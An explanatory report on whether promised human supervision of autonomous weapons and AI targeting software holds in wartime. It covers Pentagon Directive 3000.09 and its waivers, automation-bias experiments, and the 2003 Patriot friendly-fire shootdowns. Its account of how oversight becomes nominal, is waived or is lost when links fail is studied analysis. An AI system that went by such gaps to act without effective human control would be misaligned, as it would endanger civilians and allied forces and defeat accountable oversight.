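# Whether human supervision of AI weapons holds up in wartime

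## What is human supervision of a weapon, and who requires it?

Human supervision of a weapon means that a person decides whether the weapon attacks, or at least watches it and can stop it. Armies long did not need a term for this because weapons, apart from landmines, did nothing until someone aimed and fired them. Homing missiles and automatic air defences began to change that, and artificial intelligence (AI) has taken the change much further. Some drones can now pick out a target and strike it without further instruction, and software can search surveillance data and propose targets faster than a staff of analysts. Governments have mostly responded to the resulting worry by promising that a person will stay in charge of decisions to kill.

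Whether a promise of human supervision holds in wartime depends partly on what the government promised, and official statements are often imprecise about this. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said in a statement to reporters that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon's written policy does not require this.

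### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can illustrate every position a person may take in the loop.

A Patriot operator is in the loop when the system's radar tracks an incoming object and its computer classifies the object as hostile, but the launcher fires only if the operator approves.

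When the human is on the loop, Patriot attacks by itself while the operator watches, and it fires unless the operator stops it. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system both have an automatic mode of this kind for use against large salvos. Breaking Defense describes the overwhelmed operator as in effect telling the computer to pick its own targets and fire, faster than a human could.

The human is out of the loop when nobody can approve or stop an individual attack once the weapon is active. Suppose an operator is supervising an automatic Patriot battery from a distant command post when the network fails. The operator can no longer monitor the battery or give it orders, but it keeps defending its sector. This could save lives if the enemy has jammed the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

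The launcher, radar and missiles are the same in all these cases, and only a setting, a procedure or the state of a communications link differs. The point applies well beyond air defence. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", since the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Some weapons of this sort count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require human approval, so an army could drop that approval without buying a new drone.

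The Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Patriot in automatic mode meets this definition whether or not an operator is watching, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still be autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably met the definition already in the early 1990s. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This category includes homing missiles and terminal guidance, the software that steers a drone to a locked target over the last stretch of its flight, often after the operator has lost the link.

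A specific target group may be a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. This distinction quickly becomes hard to apply in use. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether a person has still selected the targets. The answer determines which rules apply.

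### Software that proposes targets

An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets but does not fire on them, and a person formally decides on the attack. An analyst might receive a list of buildings with a score beside each, check some of them against other intelligence, and pass them to a commander, who sends an aircraft with an ordinary guided bomb. By the definitions above, the human is in the loop throughout.

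Supervision can also fail with decision-support software, but for a different reason than with an automatic Patriot battery. When a weapon is autonomous, people may be unable to intervene in time, or at all. Someone can always intervene when software only proposes strikes, but they may not do so because the list is long, the commander wants strikes, and the person approving has no independent way to tell a good proposal from a bad one. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

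The two kinds of system also fall under different rules. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it largely leaves out software that only proposes targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This argument has merit, because if software has in practice chosen the target, a policy that covers only the drone or the bomb will miss the step where judgment mattered. But almost every modern strike involves some software, so a definition this wide may leave reviewers with too many systems to examine any of them closely.

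### What the law of war demands

International humanitarian law, the law of war, has no explicit rule that a person must approve each attack, but it places duties on the people and states that carry out attacks. The principle of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

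The last of these is hard to meet with a human out of the loop. A commander who releases a weapon that nobody can recall may have taken every precaution beforehand, but if a school bus then drives into the area, no one can cancel the attack. Those who favour such weapons reply that the commander can meet the duty in advance by limiting where, when and against what the weapon may operate. They add that an artillery crew cannot recall a shell either. That comparison is fair for a weapon that flies for 30 seconds, but it gets weaker the longer the weapon searches.

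Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to examine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon conducts legal reviews under its own rules. Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol make commanders responsible for preventing and punishing breaches by their subordinates.

### "Control" and "judgment"

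Because existing law does not specify what role the human must have, many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross want a further standard, meaningful human control. It has no agreed definition, but the core idea is that the person must have enough information, time and authority to make the decision. Someone who presses "approve" every few seconds, relying on a computer's label, would not meet this standard, even though that person is in the loop.

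American policy uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the phrase requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A US government white paper of 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon.

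A Patriot commander who closes a sector to friendly aircraft and switches the battery to automatic for the night has made a judgment about how, when, where and why to use force. That could well satisfy the American standard. Whether the commander has meaningful control depends on whether someone on duty can see what the battery is about to shoot at, has time to object, and can stop it from firing.

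The American wording can sensibly cover both a missile defence system and a slow-flying drone, whereas a rule that required human approval of every interception would get the missile defence crew killed. But "appropriate" sets no minimum. An official who believes that the enemy's speed makes human approval impractical can conclude that the appropriate level of judgment has fallen, and nothing in the phrase rules this out. Meaningful control would set a minimum in principle, but its supporters have not yet agreed on what it should be.

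### Directive 3000.09

The American standard comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

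Much of the directive concerns engineering and training. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or obtain more input from the operator. Operators must have an interface they can understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive's definition of failure sensibly includes jamming and degraded communications as well as software errors, but the aim is to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to achieve the lowest possible risk.

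Autonomous weapons must also pass two senior reviews. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before the weapon enters operational use, the same group must approve again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to anyone other than the target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment triggers a new review. Laboratory work and field experiments do not require senior review.

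Several classes of weapon skip the senior review altogether:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they select equipment ("materiel") as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by engaging equipment;
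- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Patriot's automatic mode falls under the exemption for defending bases. Exempt weapons must still meet the general standard of human judgment and go through testing, so the exemption is narrower than it may look. But it can be read broadly. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending" in the clause on uncrewed vehicles, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. A tank would also count as equipment, even though it usually has a crew inside.

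Any of the four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent military need or set a time limit on a waiver. On a close reading, the deputy secretary can waive only the senior review and the section that sets out its criteria; the testing rules and the duty to design for appropriate human judgment stay in force. But the review is where officials outside the weapons programme check that the design meets that standard. Without it, the people who want the weapon fielded largely judge their own compliance.

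In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had so far needed the senior review. Either no programme had crossed the threshold, or some had received waivers. A spokesperson later told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

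Congress has responded by requiring the secretary of defense to keep it informed. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The act for fiscal 2025 added annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029. Under AGORA's text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the secretary must also report each waiver within 30 days of issuing it, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

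This is only a duty to inform Congress, which cannot veto a waiver. A weapon could be in combat for weeks before a committee hears that nobody reviewed it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) also point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence acts, that the secretary need not send an update when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. They suggest requiring one, so that a wartime waiver cannot run for years without Congress being told.

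### Four ways a safeguard can fail

A promise of human supervision can be broken in four ways, and only one of them involves disobeying a rule.

A government can weaken supervision by changing the rule, as the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 did in a small way. The 2012 version had already exempted supervised defences against massed attack from senior review. The new version extended the exemption to networked defences whose operator is elsewhere. As Breaking Defense observed, this includes a Patriot battery that keeps firing after its link to the operator has failed. The change may have had good military reasons, since a concentrated air defence is vulnerable to missiles. A crew that relies on the new exemption follows the rules but provides less supervision than before.

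An official can authorise an exception while the rule stays in force. The standard example is the waiver for urgent military need. If an enemy began jamming the links to a new armed drone, the Navy could ask to field, before the senior review, a version that selects targets without an operator. If the deputy secretary signed the waiver, everyone involved would have followed the directive, and it would still apply in full to every other weapon.

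Supervision can become nominal, meaning that the person at the console still formally approves every attack but lacks the time, information or freedom to refuse. A Patriot operator with a dozen tracks on the screen and a few seconds for each provides only nominal supervision. Operators using decision-support software more often lack information. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date. An officer who approved such a target based only on the label would have been supervising nominally, though it would take evidence to establish that this happened. Nominal supervision is the hardest of the four to detect from outside, because the records show an approval every time.

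Finally, someone can break the rule, as a Patriot crew would by switching the system to automatic against orders. A much graver example comes from Ukraine. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum discusses Russian attack drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The enemy cannot jam the cable, so the operator keeps live control and can abort the attack until the end. Russian forces have used these drones to deliberately hunt civilians, a practice now called a "human safari". Mako reports that civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120 per cent in 2025, to 577 dead and 3,288 injured.

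The cable drones were under human control by any definition, which is a problem for anyone who regards such control as the remedy. Supervision lets a person apply the law, but it also lets someone who intends to break the law do so. Human control is therefore at best necessary for lawful attacks, not sufficient. Even that is disputed, since both Russia and the United States maintain that autonomous functions could make strikes more accurate.

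Distinguishing the four matters because each calls for a different remedy. Prosecutors can deal with a breach, but not with a waiver that the deputy secretary was authorized to grant. An inspector who looks only for violations would find none after a government had rewritten the rule.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the secretary of defense, 90 days to update the directive and requires the secretary to review it every year after that. The update must ensure that the forces adopt AI deliberately and that the systems do not interfere with the chain of command. It must also follow the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and ensuring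 that no vendor can disable an AI system the forces depend on.

The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it criticises rival states for neglecting appropriate human oversight. It does not tell the Pentagon to remove the human. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". An operator on the loop would meet that definition, and perhaps so would a commander who looks at the results of one night's attacks and changes the settings for the next.

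Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected mainly to the pace of the update. In a letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update which weakened the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might provoke such an incident to make the United States lose its bases in allied countries. Gallego also asked how the new text would deal with targeting recommendations from decision-support software. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried, and in comments to NOTUS expressed trust that the military would put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. That trust may be justified for malfunctions, but it is less reassuring when supervision is nominal, because a weapon that works perfectly may still be aimed at the wrong target.

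The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive, so the 2023 text is the latest publicly known version. The law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about a change but not to make it public, so the department could have revised the directive or be applying new guidance without publishing it.

Congress has been working on rules that the Pentagon could not rewrite alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what the phrase requires. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and terminate its attack,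 and fail-safe mechanisms would have to allow manual control. The military would keep records of target-selection data and logic, and a central repository would collect failures and near misses. The draft also endorses autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The target-selection records could be the most important of these provisions. An approval log shows only that an operator pressed a button, but a record of what the software proposed, and on what grounds, would let an investigator ask whether the operator had any basis for doing so.

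The draft has two weak points. Its testing requirements depend on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two thirds this year. It also does not directly address the waiver, according to Basumallik and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set the review aside. The House draft is less substantial. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and include procedures for identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

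In June the Senate bill had not yet reached the floor, and in July both texts were still committee versions awaiting negotiation. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate draft would authorize a command of this type, but legislation was still uncertain according to a Pentagon memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). That suggests, without proving it, that the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons were not yet law either. The command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

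### Russia, Britain, China and Ukraine

Russia accepts that humans must remain responsible for lethal force but rejects almost any outside definition of what that responsibility involves. In Mako's account, Russian diplomats hold that the commander who assigns a mission answers for it under existing law, and that each state may choose its own "forms and methods" of control. They have called it inappropriate to try to set a single standard, such as meaningful human control. They do list sensible measures: limits on targets, area and duration, realistic testing, operator training, and the technical means to intervene or shut the system down. A commander can satisfy these by planning the mission and keeping the power to abort it, without approving each attack.

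On paper, Russia's position is close to the American one. Both governments consider existing law sufficient and want to keep the talks inside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW decides by consensus, and its Seventh Review Conference fell in November 2026. The main difference is how much outsiders can check. The Pentagon has published its review procedure, including the offices responsible and the criteria they apply, and must report waivers to Congress. Russia states that it reviews new weapons under national procedures and asks others to accept this.

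The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. The wording therefore allows a human on the loop, and possibly one who is out of the loop by the time the weapon strikes. "Context-appropriate" is as flexible as "appropriate" in the American policy.

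China's position sounds stricter but may rule out almost no weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW talks, its delegation divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention during the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of circumstances, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions to be unacceptable, almost none would qualify, because no army has much use for a weapon it cannot switch off. Under that reading, an automatic Patriot battery would be acceptable, and so would a far more aggressive system with an off switch.

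Ukraine has been more open about where it expects the technology to go. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. His wartime forecast did not set a rule for Ukrainian troops. Mako judges that Ukraine has so far used AI for targeting support and reconnaissance with more restraint than Russia, and generally in line with the law of war.

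## Can a person under time pressure catch a machine's mistake?

Every policy described so far assumes that a supervising person can notice when the machine is wrong. Simple arithmetic shows when that person has time to do so. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon.

Suppose a radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 900 metres per second. It will arrive in about 22 seconds. If the crew's interceptor needs 10 seconds to launch and fly out, they have about 12 seconds to notice the track, judge whether it is really a missile, and decide. More operators would help against several missiles at once, since each could watch fewer tracks, but they would not add time to assess a single missile.

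Targets proposed by software usually allow more time. If the software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, that is about 167 hours of work, or seven reviewers on duty around the clock. With eight-hour shifts that means 21 people, which any sizeable army could supply, so volume alone doesn't rule out careful review. Adding reviewers doesn't help when there is less time to decide on a target than one person needs to check it, for example because a missile launcher is about to drive away.

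The daily average understates how many reviewers are needed, though, because targets arrive in bunches. Seven reviewers can clear 42 targets an hour, barely enough for 1,000 a day. If 300 targets arrive within one hour, the seven need more than seven hours to review them, and finishing within the hour would take 50 reviewers. The commander can let targets wait, find 43 more reviewers, or shorten the reviews. At one minute per review, the original seven would finish in about 43 minutes, and the log would still show that a person had approved every target.

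Armies also buy targeting software partly to reduce the number of people they need. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a system called Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 were presumably not checking finished target proposals, but a force that has cut its targeting staff a hundredfold will struggle to find 43 spare reviewers on a busy afternoon.

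### Trusting the machine too much or too little

A reviewer with a full ten minutes may still approve a bad target because of automation bias, which can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice, such as when it has mislabeled a water truck as a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

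People can also reject automated advice in favour of their own judgment even when the evidence favours the machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. An air-defence crew that dismisses a correct warning may let a missile through.

This makes it hard to write good instructions for operators. Telling them to doubt the machine more should lead them to accept fewer of its wrong answers, but may also lead them to reject more of its right ones. Ideally they would trust it as much as its reliability in the situation warrants, but in a new war nobody may know how reliable it is.

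### What the experiments found

The largest experiment on military automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.) Participants had ten seconds, or seven in some rounds, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Some of these features were partly or completely hidden. Most participants then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

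People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They changed their answers after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for those with the least and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants also switched more often when the task was harder, and slightly more often when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested.

These rates show how often participants changed their answers, not how often they were wrong, since the advice was often right. Participants also did barely better than chance on their own, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without time pressure. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so their willingness to switch does not by itself show that they trusted the advice too much.

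Horowitz and Kahn defended testing members of the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect them to differ from the junior personnel who would do this job. Their later work with Samotin gives a reason to expect a difference. In May 2025 the three ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original survey. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials with wrong AI advice, and adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the three found rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

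The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably inflated. The paper describes the sample as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. Yet it includes 516 cadet trials, and there should be only about 524 easy trials with AI advice in total (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in four ninths of them). If the sample also includes trials in which the AI gave the same answer as the participant, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

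The same problem would make the rates of automation bias too low, because a wrong AI cannot mislead someone who has already made the same mistake. If both groups were as accurate as they were in practice, the AI wrongly contradicted cadets about 200 times and civilians about 410 times. On that rough estimate, cadets gave in about 10 per cent of the time and civilians about 35 per cent, a larger advantage for the cadets than before the correction.

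It is less clear how well this result applies to soldiers in combat. Cadets are still training to be officers, and fewer than half of the 529 whom the course director emailed volunteered. ChatGPT came out during the three years between the two surveys. West Point also selects able applicants, so its training may not explain the difference, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it does. Above all, a 12-minute survey involves no fear or fatigue and puts no real aircraft at risk. The experiment suggests that lay samples overstate how often trained people follow bad advice on a task they understand, but it did not measure how officers perform ten hours into a shift.

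People deferred much more in an experiment with simulated killing. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot that had said it could make mistakes then gave its opinion, which was actually random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

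In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In the second, with 423 people, they reversed it in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Participants still reversed 65 per cent of the time when a bare machine displayed its answer in a text box, so the effect did not depend on a lifelike robot. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it than those who changed it.

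Holbrook and colleagues put no limit on how long participants could deliberate, so haste cannot explain the result. Participants had nothing to check their answers against, because the marked image was gone and they remembered it only faintly. In the easier rounds, people judging aircraft could still compare the picture with a guide. This suggests that being able to verify an answer matters at least as much as having time to do it, although the experiments also differed in their samples and wording. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military target identification. But as in much targeting work, participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless.

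People resist a machine's advice more readily on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study published in November 2025, participants weighed military dilemmas with advice from either a robot or a human. Many in the robot group wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none reported following its advice blindly. This is mildly reassuring, but it relies on participants' own accounts of their reasoning. Officers may also still accept software's factual estimates, such as whether a building is empty, even if they would never let it decide whether a strike is worth ten civilian lives.

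### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews killed three allied airmen in two incidents during the invasion of Iraq. In the first incident, a person was in the loop and followed the rules.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Its transponder, which answers electronic "friend or foe" queries, had stopped working, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened next.

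As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path fitted the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad, covering many missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, they fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

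The crew learned almost nothing new by querying the aircraft, because the computer already used the absence of a friend-or-foe reply as one of its grounds for classifying a track as hostile. Asking someone with a wider view of the airspace would have been a better check. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

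Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified it once its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and people who think a missile is coming at them find it hard to wait. The US investigation found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service (2004), and nobody was charged or disciplined.

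The second shootdown happened after commanders had added a safeguard, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with air-defence systems, led much of the Army's follow-up work. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

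Then electromagnetic interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. The battalion officer directing the battle ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and hit it, killing the pilot.

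The second look failed because making a launcher ready now also gave consent to fire. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them, and he attributes the board's recommendation to hindsight.

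In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response (Fox News, *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*).

The Defense Science Board (2005), an outside advisory panel to the Pentagon, judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not skies crowded with friendly aircraft. During the war, Patriot batteries faced nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

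The ratio matters because when real targets are rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong in a large share of its alarms. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Across 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms along with nine correct ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. The actual record was similar, as Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which hit allied aircraft. An operator who had learned only that the system was almost never wrong would have had little reason to suspect that so many of its alarms could be false.

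### The USS Vincennes

The standard example of people failing when the machine was right is from 1988. On 3 July, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Gulf when its Aegis system tracked Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus heading out across the water. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was climbing at low speed inside a civilian air corridor. The crew mistook it for a fast jet descending, perhaps to attack the ship.

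Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that the sailors then passed the false readings to the captain, Will Rogers, who ordered two missiles launched. The missiles killed all 290 people on board the Iranian jet. The ship's computer records later contradicted the crew, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role".

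The crew had reason to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. Once they believed that an Iranian fighter was coming, they apparently read the numbers to fit that belief. Their superiors were lenient. The approval attached to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) called for withdrawing an administrative censure.

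*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the case as an example of bias against automation. It says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not seem to recognise this information. Press reports on the inquiry support only a narrower claim, that the radar measured speed and altitude correctly and the operators misread it. The difference matters because someone who misreads a number has not decided to distrust the machine. Fogarty's phrase fits a misreading better. The Vincennes case is therefore strong evidence that stress can cause errors in even a simple reading, but weaker evidence of algorithm aversion.

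*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the two American systems along with the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, which involved other systems.

### How the Army and the Navy trained their crews

Patriot and Aegis have much the same automatic functions, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita find that the US Army and Navy used them with nearly opposite attitudes.

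Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics found that training relied on rote drills rather than judgment. The system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged this. Hawley recalls reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but says the Army came home confident, then cut training and staffed crews with less experienced people. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, and after the 2003 shootdowns a senior technical investigator told him it had predicted everything.

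The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the friend-or-foe equipment may be faulty and urges crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unknown contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The same conditions led the Patriot crew to shoot down the Tornado.

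The comparison cannot show which approach is safer. Both services made serious errors, and a few disasters in very different circumstances make a poor sample. The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it may reflect lessons from that day rather than the training the ship's crew had received. The comparison does show that procedure and training can greatly shift the balance between person and machine without any change to the hardware.

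### Would the machine do better alone?

Defenders of automation can reply that people are a poor safeguard because, unlike computers, they get tired, frightened and distracted. The record partly supports them. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and the Defense Science Board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Hawley considers this kind of engagement too fast and complex for a person to control directly. The passengers on the airliner shot down by the Vincennes would have lived if the ship's crew had believed the altitude on the screen.

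Restoring human control can also weaken missile defence. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing even in self-defence without its specific permission. No Patriot killed an allied pilot after that, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles.

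But a machine that outperforms people on average can still fail badly in particular situations. Hawley calls Patriot's software brittle, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably, and those are the cases left to the operator. Machine errors can also be less independent than human ones. If the software defines a hostile missile too broadly, every battery may make the same mistake, whereas a tired sailor misreads one screen on one ship.

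Better automation can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is probably because someone who has watched a system be right 500 times stops checking it. The general who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the war described the operator's problem to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

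Hawley concludes that air defence is stuck on a "dangerous middle ground", where the automation is too unreliable to leave alone but people cannot reliably supervise it. He still supports near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles. That exception is sensible because few innocent objects resemble a ballistic missile falling on a city. The same reasoning does not apply to a single aircraft descending without a transponder, because many innocent objects look like that.

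A good record in missile defence does not show that software can reliably propose targets on the ground. When a missile gets through, the army sees the damage and soon learns how well its defences work. If software labels the wrong house as a target and aircraft destroy it, the people who approved the strike may never learn of the mistake, so nobody can confidently claim that the software makes fewer mistakes than they do.

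### Training, interfaces and second reviewers

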